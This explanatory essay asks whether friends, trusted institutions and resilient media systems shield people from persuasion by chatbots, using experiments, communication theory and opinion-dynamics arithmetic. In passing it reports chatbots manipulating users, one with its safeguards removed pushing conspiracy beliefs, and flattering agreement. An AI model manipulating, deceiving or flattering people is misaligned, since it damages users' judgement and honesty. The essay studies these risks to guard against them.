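# Does social embeddedness protect people from persuasion by conversational AI?

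## What social embeddedness means and how persuasion is measured

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a test of whether a chatbot could change voters' minds in a single conversation. In one part of a larger experiment, at the end of September 2026, about 500 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota took an online survey. They first said how far they supported a universal basic income, including a version in which the US government pays every adult citizen about $1,500 a month. Each voter then talked with a chatbot that argued against the position they had given. No friend took part in the conversation, and no editor read the chatbot's claims before the voter saw them. When the voters answered the same questions again, their views had moved, on average, toward the side the chatbot had argued.

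Research on older kinds of political messages and misinformation gives some reason to think people are harder to persuade than that. People usually encounter such messages with others or discuss them afterwards, and they live in places where newspapers, courts and scientific bodies contest false claims. A private conversation with a chatbot may bypass much of this. Whether it does depends partly on the facts and partly on how we define persuasion, embeddedness and protection, terms that researchers have used loosely.

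### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion in this field commonly has a broad meaning: influence on what someone believes or does that the person could in principle resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes that a manipulated person does not fully know or understand how someone is influencing them.

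The distinction between honest argument and manipulation is clear in theory but hard to apply. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. A chatbot can likewise mix good evidence with a misleading statistic in one reply. Researchers usually measure persuasion with a questionnaire before and after a conversation, which shows how much someone's answers changed but not how the chatbot changed them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) count manipulative cues in the chatbot's text separately. They call the change in participants "persuasive efficacy" because honest argument may have produced some of it.

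Friends also manipulate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists peer pressure among everyday tactics, describing it as convincing someone that a choice will bring disapproval, scorn or rejection from her friends. Close ties are therefore not a purely rational check on a chatbot's influence. Friends will sometimes rely on social pressure when the chatbot has better evidence.

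### Embeddedness of a person and of a belief

"Social embeddedness" has two meanings in this literature, and they come apart easily.

A person's social embeddedness is how many people they are close to and how much they talk with and rely on them. It stays the same whichever opinion is under discussion. Campos-Castillo (2026) has this meaning in mind in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* when she argues that people with fewer other sources of companionship will depend more on a chatbot that provides it.

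The social embeddedness of a belief is the extent to which the people close to someone share it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) measured this and called it simply "social embeddedness". Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, then answered whether people close to them had "ever told you that they agree with this conspiracy theory". They answered on a slider from 0 to 100, with labels running from none of them, through one or two, to all of them. This measure differs from social embeddedness in the sense of how many friends a person has. A man whose only friend has told him they agree with the theory could truthfully choose 100, while a woman with thirty friends who have never discussed it would choose 0.

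The slider also relies on believers' own reports about people close to them, and believers may misjudge what others think. In the Masters of Scale interview *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*, the persuasion researcher David Rand said that conspiracy believers massively overestimate how many other people share their belief. The error may be smaller on the slider, because Rand was talking about estimates of people in general, while the slider asks only what close others have said aloud.

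The two meanings also differ in what they would protect. Friends who share a belief may help someone hold on to it, whether it is true or false. If a woman's whole family thinks that a vaccine contains microchips, their agreement could make her harder to persuade, whether the chatbot is misleading or accurate. This matters because chatbots can push people toward false beliefs as well as away from them. In experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as it lowered it.

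A small change in someone's view after a conversation is therefore evidence of resistance, but only sometimes of protection. When a question has a factual answer, protection should mean that people end up with a more accurate view than they would have had without their friends, or at least avoid a less accurate one. The question of basic income has no such answer because the disagreement is partly about values. Researchers can still check whether the chatbot's factual claims were true and whether the person had a fair chance to examine them, but they can't determine either from how far the person's view moved.

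### What could protect someone, and when

Writers on misinformation have proposed three kinds of protection, which are close ties, institutional trust and resilience to misinformation. Institutional trust is an individual's confidence in bodies such as government, science, courts and the news media, even if the individual never deals with them directly. Resilience to misinformation refers to the features of a whole country or community that limit how far false information spreads and how much effect it has. These protections don't always occur together, since a lonely person can live in a resilient country and someone with a large family can distrust every institution in it.

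Any of these could affect persuasion at several points. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist John Zaller's observation that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. Adding what happens afterwards gives three stages. Exposure is whether a persuasive message reaches a person. Acceptance is whether a person who receives it changes their view. Persistence is how much of the change remains days, weeks or months later.

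Some invented numbers show why all three matter. Suppose that 5% of a population has a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, that the conversation moves those people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that 40% of the movement remains after a month. The average view in the population has then shifted by

0.05 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.2 points.

Halving any one of the three factors halves the result. Friends could protect someone as much by answering her political questions, so that she never asks a chatbot, as by making her sceptical while she is chatting or changing her mind back the following week. A study that measured only acceptance would miss the first and third of these effects.

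Two real cases show how other people can influence a chatbot user at different points. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, who photographed her ballot and asked the chatbot Claude whom to choose. It declined at first. When she asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and help her vote strategically, it linked to voter guides and recommended a candidate for mayor. Nobody else took part in the conversation, but the links gave her the views of organisations she was inclined to trust. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, used a chatbot to compare school board candidates, then checked his picks with friends who knew local politics better. They agreed with his reasoning. Had they objected, they would have done so after the chatbot made its case but before he voted, a kind of protection that affects whether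 persuasion lasts. Neither chatbot was instructed to persuade anyone, so these are cases of advice more than campaigning, but other people could have influenced the user at the same points if it had been.

### A post in a feed and a private chat

Much of what researchers know about how social ties protect people from persuasion comes from studies of messages that many people can see. A chatbot conversation differs from a social media post in several ways that affect what other people could do about it.

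| | Post in a feed | Private chat |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Many people receive the same text | One person |
| Length | Often a few sentences, read in seconds | Often several exchanges over some minutes, and sometimes many sessions |
| Tailoring | To a group at most, in the usual case | To what this person has just written |
| Replies to objections | From other users, if anyone answers | From the chatbot, at once |
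| Visibility to others | Friends, critics and fact-checkers can see it and respond | Nobody sees it unless the user shows them |

In the UK experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), people could leave after two turns and still receive their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Chen and colleagues had participants hold shorter conversations with a chatbot about college tuition for undocumented immigrants. In the median conversation, the participant typed about 100 words and the chatbot wrote 258.

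El-Sayed and colleagues think some of these features create a new kind of risk. A chatbot can adjust its approach as the person responds, it can influence them over a long period in steps too small to notice, and there are far too many conversations for humans to review. The last row of the table seems the most important for social embeddedness. A cousin who sees a false post can reply with a correction that later readers will see, but she cannot reply to a chat she does not know about.

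Privacy could also change why people shift their views. *Attitude change* (Wood, 2000), a review of the field, describes a traditional assumption among researchers that the wish to be correct leads people to think through a message's content and produces lasting private change, while concern for other people's approval works by a different route. If this assumption holds, a view adopted in a chat, where there is no audience to impress, may depend less on how it looks to others than one adopted at a dinner table. However, Wood presented this as an assumption, and a user might come to want the chatbot's approval.

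### How to read an effect

Researchers randomly assign participants to have a persuasive conversation or to join a comparison group, then compare the two groups' views afterwards. Random assignment means that the groups differ on average only in the conversation. The comparison group usually chats with a bot too, but about a harmless topic, such as impressions of autumn in the study by Velez and colleagues or the merits of cats and dogs in *Just the Facts*. Without a comparison group, a study that recruits firm believers would find some decline in belief even if the chatbot had no effect, because people who happen to give an unusually high answer once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time.

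Researchers report the difference between the groups in several units, of which the simplest is points on the scale that participants used. In *Just the Facts*, that scale ran from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). A fall from 80 to 65 is an effect of 15 points, but the person is still inclined to believe. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. An average shift of 10 points could also come from one person in five moving by 50 points while the others do not change.

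Researchers usually compare results from different scales by converting them to standard deviations (SDs), a measure of the typical spread of answers in a sample. If answers on a 100-point scale typically lie about 25 points from the average, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. The same shift in points can look larger in SDs when a sample's answers lie closer together. For example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand kept only people who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or higher, and answers in a group chosen this way vary less than the general public's.

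An effect in percentage points is a change in the share of people who end up on one side. The same effect can look very different in each unit. Velez and colleagues put the effect of the basic income conversation at 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. They also imagined a referendum on the $1,500 payment, counting every supporter as a vote for it and everyone neutral or opposed as a vote against. By that count, the shift was 21 percentage points. It was that large because many people are near the middle of the scale, where a small change in opinion can change their vote. Hackenburg and colleagues also report "percentage points", but they mean points of agreement on a 0 to 100 scale, so an effect of 10 in their work does not mean that 10 people in every hundred changed sides.

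Each estimate comes with a margin of uncertainty, normally a 95% confidence interval. For the 0.36 SD above, the interval runs from 0.305 to 0.412. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but they do not establish that there was none.

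A moderator is a characteristic that makes a treatment work better or worse for some people. If close ties protect people while a chatbot is arguing with them, ties should appear as a moderator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot argues for a false claim and participants then rate their belief in it from 0 to 100:

| | After a harmless chat | After the persuasive chat | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
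| People with few close ties | 50 | 62 | 12 points |
| People with many close ties | 44 | 50 | 6 points |

Ties moderate the effect here, because people with many ties moved half as far as people with few. They still moved by 6 points, so they are not immune. The first column shows that people with few ties believed the claim more to begin with, by 6 points. A survey could find that initial gap without a chatbot, so it is not evidence of who is easier to persuade.

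Moderators are hard to establish. Suppose each effect in the table has an interval of 5 points on either side, so that one runs from 7 to 17 and the other from 1 to 11. Both effects are clearly above zero. The difference between them is 6 points, but its interval runs from about −1 to 13 because it combines the uncertainty from both groups. A study may therefore be large enough to show that a chatbot persuades people but too small to show whether it persuades isolated people more. Researchers also cannot assign social ties at random, as they can conversations. People with few ties may be older, poorer or less trusting than others, and any of these differences could explain a gap in persuasion. Measuring ties before the conversation, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand did with their slider, helps by preventing the chatbot from influencing the answers, but it does not remove these existing differences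 between people.

### What a survey experiment leaves out

Most of the evidence on chatbot persuasion comes from survey experiments, which randomly assign recruited participants a message or conversation within a questionnaire. These experiments measure acceptance well, but they fix exposure, because the researchers pay people to have the conversation and the chatbot always raises the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues question how many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with a chatbot outside a survey. Velez and colleagues note that persuasion experiments have long found larger effects than appear in ordinary life, and cite a 1959 article on the discrepancy by the psychologist Carl Hovland. A field experiment, a randomized study in people's ordinary lives, lets exposure vary but gives researchers much less control over what people read and discuss.

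In the survey experiment, participants also respond without their friends present. A participant may draw on what her friends have taught her, and perhaps on some idea of what they would say, but she has no occasion to ask them. If such a study finds that people with many ties change their views as much as people with few, it shows that having friends made little difference during nine minutes when participants could not consult them. It does not test whether friends would have helped if participants had shown them the conversation. Follow-up surveys come somewhat closer to capturing friends' influence, because participants return to their usual company in between. Chen and colleagues questioned people again after five weeks, and 3,412 of the original 5,198 answered. Those answers already reflected any influence from friends and family, but without a record of their conversations, nobody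 can separate that influence from simple forgetting.

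## Theories of how ties and trust resist a persuader

Most theories of why friends and institutions weaken persuasion are older than chatbots. They are about a radio station, newspaper or party leader sending one message to a large audience. They differ on where people's resistance comes from, so they lead to different predictions about a persuader that talks to one person in private.

### Opinion leaders

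During the 1940 presidential campaign, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed voters around Sandusky, Ohio, to learn how radio and newspapers affected their choices. The media appeared to change few minds, and conversations with other people appeared to matter more. The researchers came to suspect that the "opinion leaders" in these conversations followed political news more closely than the people they influenced, as Lazarsfeld's co-author Elihu Katz (2022) recalls in *His Master's Voice*. This became the two-step flow hypothesis, that ideas travel from the media to opinion leaders and from them to less active people. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed the studies that followed and judged the hypothesis largely corroborated, though much refined. *Personal Influence*, by Katz and Lazarsfeld, reported one of those studies, from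 Decatur, Illinois, and stressed the role of the primary group, meaning the family, friends and workmates whom someone sees regularly.

Katz (1987), in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*, described the primary group as both a network of information and a source of social pressure. A friend can tell you what an advertisement left out, and can also think less of you for believing it. Katz called media influence "direct" when it reaches people without passing through defences such as personal relations and selectivity, the habit of attending to what suits one's existing views. A chatbot conversation bypasses personal relations because no opinion leader stands between the chatbot and the user, but selectivity remains because the user still decides whether to bring up politics and when to close the window. The two-step flow therefore gives some reason to think a chatbot will be more persuasive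 than a broadcast to the people it reaches, but no reason to think it will reach many people.

Even in the broadcast era, friends did not protect people from all media influence. Katz noted that when news coverage leads people to judge a president on drug policy rather than foreign affairs, the influence comes "masked as information rather than persuasion", and people's defences are less likely to stop it. A voter who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure is in a similar position.

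The sociologist Todd Gitlin argued in 1978 that the whole tradition had exaggerated the importance of opinion leaders, who he thought were mere conduits for the media. Katz replied that an opinion leader actively selects and interprets. Their dispute matters again if one person in a family uses a chatbot heavily and repeats its arguments over dinner. On Gitlin's view, she extends the chatbot's reach to relatives who have never used it, while on Katz's view she throws out the bad arguments first. The studies of the 1940s could not settle the dispute, and Katz acknowledged critics' complaint that researchers had generalized too freely from Sandusky in 1940 and Elmira, New York, in 1948.

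### Opinions anchored in groups

In *Informal Social Communication*, the psychologist Leon Festinger (1950) examined what makes an opinion feel correct to the person who holds it. He arranged opinions on a scale according to how far a person can test them alone. At one end, someone who thinks a surface is unbreakable can hit it with a hammer, and if it breaks, other people's assurances will do little to restore the belief. At the other end, someone who believes things would be better if the losing candidate had won the election can't test that belief, so their confidence depends on whether the people around them agree.

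Only some people's agreement makes a belief feel valid. In Festinger's example, a member of the Ku Klux Klan needs other Klansmen to share his racial attitudes, but not northern liberals. According to Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), people experience their beliefs as valid when others who are sufficiently like them share those beliefs. Sociologists use the term "reference group" for the group against which someone measures an opinion.

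Festinger also described how such groups bring back a member whose opinion has changed. When members notice a disagreement, they feel pressure to talk about it, and they direct most of the talk at whoever differs most from them. The pressure is greater in groups that people want to stay in, and infrequent contact restrains it. If Festinger was right, a chatbot can change a woman's opinion during the conversation, and her friends will start to pull it back only when she expresses the new view to them.

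Social ties could also protect a user during the conversation itself. Hyman (1960) pointed out that people can think of a much wider range of groups than they meet in daily life. A user alone with a chatbot may therefore still think of her friends, and hesitate because she knows their views. That protection would depend on her knowing what they think about the subject.

The same anchoring can also change people's attitudes. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb joined the new Bennington College in Vermont in 1934 (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). Beginning in 1935, he measured students' political attitudes when they arrived and again shortly before they graduated. Most came from wealthy, conservative families, and on average they left considerably more liberal. *Reference Groups*, an encyclopedia entry, describes how Newcomb used interviews and repeated tests to identify which students had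 adopted the college community as their reference group. Those who had not, often because they stayed close to their families, tended to change less.

The Bennington study is weaker evidence for group influence than its fame suggests. The students were not randomly assigned to the college, they were taking courses there, and the Depression was changing many people's politics at the time. Newcomb, who taught at the college, had joined the Socialist Party in the early 1930s, so the students' teachers may have influenced them as well as their peers did. Still, the study suggests that people rarely give up one group that anchors their views without finding another. A chatbot can offer arguments but no community, so the changes it produces should last longest when the user already knows, or soon finds, a group that welcomes the new view.

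That assumes the user does not come to value the chatbot's own approval. An unfamiliar chatbot probably exerts mostly what Wood calls informational influence, in which people accept what others say as evidence, since few users care about its approval after nine minutes of conversation. A companion chatbot that someone has talked to every night for a year could also exert normative influence, in which people conform to what others expect of them.

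### Receiving and accepting messages

The political scientist John Zaller gave friends a much smaller role. His 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* set out the four axioms of the Receive-Accept-Sample model. Masaryk University's course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* gives the first as the claim that people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to encounter and understand messages about it. The second, also in the handout, is that people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they have enough background knowledge to see the conflict. The third is that recent thoughts come to mind more easily. The fourth is that people answer survey questions by averaging across whatever considerations are salient at that moment, according to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020).

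The first two axioms pull in opposite directions, because knowledgeable people receive more messages but reject more of those they receive. Invented numbers make the consequence easier to see:

| Political knowledge | Receive the message | Accept it if received | Change in ordinary life | Change if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
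| High | 90% | 20% | 18% | 20% |

Moderately informed people change their views most in ordinary life, but the least informed should change most in a survey experiment that pays everyone to talk with the chatbot. Such an experiment could therefore misidentify who is vulnerable in ordinary life, even if it measured participants' reactions correctly.

The last two axioms concern timing. Suppose a man can think of one reason to support a basic income and four to oppose it, so 20% of his considerations are favourable. A chatbot then gives him three new favourable ones. If he answers a survey straight away, four of his eight considerations favour the policy, or 50%. A month later he remembers only one of the three, and the share has fallen to two in six, or 33%. This decline comes from forgetting, so it can happen even if he has no friends and nobody argues against the policy.

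Ties and trust would work mostly through cues about who is speaking. Zaller thought that people facing a confusing number of issues often adopt the positions of political figures they trust. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he offered 2008 survey data on the best-informed quarter of registered voters. Of those who wanted to stay in Iraq, 89% did not favour government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who wanted to pull out. A view on Iraq implies nothing about the climate, so he suspected that people had taken both positions from the same leaders. He admitted that the pattern could also arise if well-informed people each reasoned from their own values.

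A chatbot's arguments usually come without a party label. A Republican who hears a Democratic senator make an argument knows to be wary of it, but when a neutral-sounding assistant makes the same argument, well-informed users have to recognize its political slant for themselves. A one-sided chat also lacks the competing arguments that voters hear in a campaign, which Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, represented as two opposing flows of messages. A friend who disagrees, or a newspaper, could supply the missing side.

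Twenty years after publishing his book, Zaller thought the core of the model was sound but that he had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. Political leaders find some attitudes, such as hatred of taxes, very hard to shape. He also cited Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions and then give those positions little weight when they vote. If the same is true of positions adopted from chatbots, a chatbot that greatly changes people's survey answers could have little effect on how they vote.

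### Epistemic vigilance

All three accounts so far place much of the protection outside the individual, in friends, groups or party leaders. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people also have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Listeners benefit from communication only if speakers do not routinely deceive them, so they reason that the ability to communicate must have evolved together with some ability to check what others say. This checking need not be conscious. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide but still keep a slight watch.

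A well-known experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, however, seems to show that people believe first and check afterwards. They gave participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Distracted participants later tended to remember the false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to check the statements, because nothing followed from them. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the procedure with statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. This is good evidence against the idea that people believe everything by default, but it doesn't show how well they check a fluent, detailed argument on a subject they care about.

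Some of the checking concerns the source. A reliable informant must be competent and mean well towards the listener. People are poor at detecting lies from behaviour, even with training, so a chatbot's lack of a face is probably not a serious handicap for the user. The loss of reputation as a deterrent to deception seems more important. Someone who deceives people she sees every week may face consequences later, and her friends can compare what she told them. A user cannot easily find out what a chatbot told someone else, and an anonymous campaign that runs one has little reputation to lose.

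People also check what they are told against what they already believe. If Lucy tells you that Gil is 22 and you thought he was a doctor, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil, because medical training takes years. The check uses only the few beliefs that the conversation has brought to mind, and persuaders exploit this by reminding people of beliefs that support their claim. In an example from the paper, Andy tells Barbara he doubts that their friend Steve has a girlfriend, and she mentions how often Steve has been going to New York lately. A chatbot can choose its reminders in the same way, based on what the user has just typed, and it can do so honestly or selectively.

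Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that reasoning evolved for arguing with others. People look for reasons that support their own side and examine other people's reasons more carefully. This works well when a group disagrees and wants the right answer, because its members share the work of finding and checking reasons. Without dissent, people grow overconfident or adopt stronger versions of what they already thought. The theory is fairly reassuring about a chatbot that argues against the user, because the user will examine its case and should accept more of it when the evidence is good. A chatbot that agrees with the user for months is more worrying. Mercier later argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are harder to fool than most observers think and that attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail. Most of his cases involve messages sent to crowds, and such messages cannot answer each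 listener's objections.

Vigilance works less well on beliefs that circulate through a whole population. Sperber and colleagues point out that wide agreement is a reason to believe something only if people reached the belief independently, and often they all got it from one source without anyone noticing. Institutions such as courts and peer review can do some of this checking for people who could not do it themselves, if people trust the institutions and that trust is deserved.

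### Opinion change as a weighted average

How much difference could ties make? A simple mathematical model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, helps to show what the answer depends on. It represents each person's opinion as a number and assumes that people repeatedly average their own opinion with those of others:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j's opinion. Each person's weights, including the weight wᵢᵢ on their own current view, are never negative and add up to 1. In a connected group where nobody is immovable, repeated averaging normally leads everyone to the same opinion.

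Real groups often go on disagreeing. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen allowed for this by letting people hold on to their starting positions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

The number λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how open person i is to influence. When λᵢ is 1, the formula is the same as DeGroot's, and when it is 0, the person's opinion never changes.

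The following illustration uses DeGroot's version with invented numbers. Each week a woman gives her friends a total weight b, a chatbot a weight c, and her own current view the rest. Her friends stay at F on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot always argues for M. Her view next week is

x(t + 1) = (1 − b − c) x(t) + bF + cM.

She stops moving when next week's view equals this week's. Setting the two equal gives

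x = (bF + cM) / (b + c).

Let the woman and her friends start at 50, let the chatbot argue for 80, and let c be 0.1.

| Weight on friends (b) | After 1 week | After 5 weeks | After 10 weeks | Where she settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 53 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 53 | 58.3 | 59.7 | 60 |
| 0 | 53 | 62.3 | 69.5 | 80 |

The friends make no difference in the first week but a large difference by the end. She starts out agreeing with them, so they can't pull her back until the chatbot has changed her view. An experiment with one conversation and an immediate questionnaire would find the same 3-point effect in every row, and researchers might conclude that friends offer no protection.

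Friends also matter if the chatbot stops after the first week. With b at 0.4, each further week with her friends removes 40% of the remaining change, and after four weeks she is at 50.4. With b at 0 she stays at 53, because the model leaves out forgetting.

Trust in institutions can enter the formula in the same way. Suppose the woman has no friends but gives a weight of 0.2 to a public health agency whose position is 50. She settles at 60, just as she would if she gave that weight to friends.

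### When the friends use the same chatbot

Now let the friends consult the chatbot too, with the same weights as the woman. Everyone starts at 50 and hears the same case for 80, so they all move together. Averaging with people who hold your own view changes nothing, and b drops out of the calculation:

x(t + 1) = (1 − c) x(t) + cM

The whole group drifts to 80. It reaches 69.5 after ten weeks, the same as the woman with no friends, so her friends do not slow the drift. This is the problem of independence that Sperber and colleagues raised about popular beliefs. Five friends who repeat an argument from one chatbot sound like five sources, and the woman may become more confident than she would have been alone.

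Even friends who don't use the chatbot are influenced by it through her if they give some weight to what she thinks. Because the chatbot is then the only participant whose position never changes, everyone still ends at 80, but it takes longer. The protection in the table therefore requires friends whom the chatbot doesn't influence, either directly or through her.

Other fixed points would stop the drift. If everyone in the group also gives a weight of 0.2 to the health agency, and the agency stays at 50, the group settles at 60. Trust in an institution could therefore keep protecting people after their friends no longer do, as long as the institution does not take its position from the chatbot. Stubbornness has a similar effect. In Friedkin and Johnsen's version, with λ at 0.9 for everyone and no agency, the group settles at about 64. A person with no friends and the same λ would settle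 there too, so the number of ties still makes no difference. If half the group use a chatbot that argues for 80 and the other half use one that argues for 20, the group's average stays at 50, provided everyone listens to all the others equally.

### How far to trust the arithmetic

Fixed weights are probably the least realistic assumption. A user who finds a chatbot helpful with tax forms may come to trust it on taxation policy. If c rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while b stays at 0.4, the woman settles at 60 instead of 56. If she also sees less of her friends, so that b falls to 0.1, she settles at 70. But catching the chatbot in an error might lower c permanently. Isolated people may also give chatbots more weight from the start, and then ties would make a difference in the first week after all.

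The formula also assumes that she hears her friends' views on the subject every week. Few friends discuss immigration or basic income that often. If the subject comes up in one week out of ten on average, a weight of 0.4 has the effect of a weight of 0.04, and she settles at about 71. In practice, how rarely friends discuss a subject may be the main limit on the protection they provide.

If she knew what her friends thought, the averaging would pull her back even if they didn't know she had changed her mind. But Festinger also expected friends to argue with someone who had moved away from their view, which they can do only if they know about the change. So b would be smaller if she didn't tell them about the chat.

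The formula works the same way whoever is right. Suppose the accurate answer is 80 and the friends are mistaken. With b at 0.4, they hold her at 56, 24 points too low, while the woman with no friends reaches 80. The formula also leaves out reasons, so a fabricated statistic and a sound one count equally if c is the same. People who check content as Sperber and colleagues describe would give the sound one more weight.

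### Predictions that evidence can check

The theories differ most clearly in their predictions about people's views some weeks after a conversation with a chatbot. Festinger's theory predicts that a change in view will fade faster among people who discuss the subject with friends who disagree with it. Zaller's predicts that the change will fade for nearly everyone as they forget the chatbot's arguments. To distinguish between the two, researchers need a follow-up survey and a record of what people discussed in between.

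Hyman's point about imagined groups implies that people talking to a chatbot will move less on an opinion they know their friends share. The weighted average, with equal trust in the chatbot, implies no difference. On either view, the number of friends someone has should predict little unless isolated people trust chatbots more. Sperber and colleagues think that people reasoning alone usually imagine an exchange with someone else, and that encouraging them to do so should improve their reasoning. Researchers could test this by asking some users to picture a sceptical friend's reply before they answer the chatbot, then checking whether those users reject more of its false claims than other users do and accept as many of its true ones.

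If people rely on cues, as Zaller thought, telling users that a political party runs the chatbot should make it less persuasive to well-informed opponents of that party, even when its arguments stay the same. If people mainly check content, replacing good evidence with bad should reduce the chatbot's persuasiveness more than the label does.

Testing whether friends are independent requires a different design that assigns whole groups of friends. In some groups one member would talk with the chatbot, and in others everyone would. If the weighted-average model is roughly right, a lone user's view should drift back towards her friends' views over the following weeks, while views in the groups where everyone used the chatbot should stay closer to where it left them.

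## Surveys of trust, isolation and belief in misinformation

Surveys cannot test those predictions directly, because researchers don't control whether respondents talk to a chatbot or how many friends they have. Surveys can show whether people who believe false claims trust institutions less, or feel more alone, than people who don't, but this is only indirect evidence about who a chatbot would persuade more easily.

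### Why some countries seem more resilient

In *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) tried to explain why fabricated political stories are a bigger problem in some democracies than in others. They defined a resilient country as one where disinformation reaches few people, and those it does reach are less inclined to support or share it. They drew on earlier research to identify seven conditions that should strengthen or weaken this resilience.

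Trust in the news should help protect people from misinformation because distrustful people turn to alternative sources, some of which publish falsehoods. Strong public broadcasters should make the public better informed and push commercial rivals to improve their reporting. If most people follow the same few outlets, someone who sees a false story is more likely to see it corrected. A large advertising market should increase misinformation because fabricated stories earn more where more people can click on them.

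| Favourable condition | How they measured it | Relationship with reported exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Little populist communication | Populist parties' votes, leaders' speeches | −0.10 |
| Low polarization | Experts' ratings of society and online media | 0.30 |
| High trust in news | Survey answers about news in general and news people use | −0.56* |
| Strong public broadcasting | Audience share and funding of public television | −0.16 |
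| Shared news sources | Share of people using the most popular outlet | 0.32 |
| Small online market | Number of people online | −0.41* |
| Little use of social media for news | Survey answers about reading and sharing news there | −0.62* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant relationship. A negative number is the expected result, since favourable conditions should go with less exposure.

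Humprecht and colleagues first sorted the countries by their scores on all seven conditions. The largest group, which had the most favourable scores, contained Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a more polarized group with lower trust. The United States stood alone because of its huge market, weak public broadcasting and fragmented audience. The sample supposedly covered 18 democracies, but the groups contain only 17 and omit France.

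Because sorting countries in this way does not show whether the conditions make any difference, Humprecht and colleagues also used them to predict how many people in each country said they had come across "completely made-up" stories in the past week. The seven conditions together explained 83% of the variation between countries, and trust in the news was one of the strongest predictors.

With only 18 countries, though, seven columns of random numbers would explain about 41% of the variation on average (7 divided by 17). The seven conditions explained 83%, well above that, so the result probably reflects something real. But when the researchers replaced the survey answers with experts' ratings of how much disinformation governments and parties spread, the conditions explained only 40%, about as much as random numbers would, and trust in the news was no longer a significant predictor.

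Humprecht and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the survey answers. People who believe a fabricated story do not report having seen one. Suppose that half the people in each of two countries see a fabricated story. In the first country, 80% of them recognize it as fabricated, so 40% of the population report exposure. In the second, only 40% recognize it, so 20% report exposure, and the second country looks more resilient even though more of its people were fooled. Distrust could also raise reported exposure directly, because someone who thinks newspapers lie will count some accurate stories as made up, even if they never see a fabricated one.

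Chan, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025) have since extended the framework well beyond the West, combining it with survey data from 91,061 people in 46 countries on six continents. This largely solves the problem of having too few countries, but they again measured only perceived exposure.

### From countries to individuals

A pattern across countries may not hold among the people within them. Countries with high trust might also have good broadcasters, which could protect trusting and distrustful residents alike. In that case, a distrustful Dane would be as well protected as her trusting neighbours, and persuading her to trust the news would not protect her further.

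In a follow-up first published in 2021, Humprecht, Esser and colleagues therefore asked individuals in Belgium, France, Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the US whether they would pass on disinformation. The answers differed widely between countries. According to the University of Zurich, one in four Americans could imagine sharing a false post claiming that China had developed the coronavirus as a bioweapon, compared with one in ten people in Switzerland. Extreme political views were associated with sharing in some countries and low education in others. Only heavy social media use, use of alternative media and support for populist parties predicted sharing across countries.

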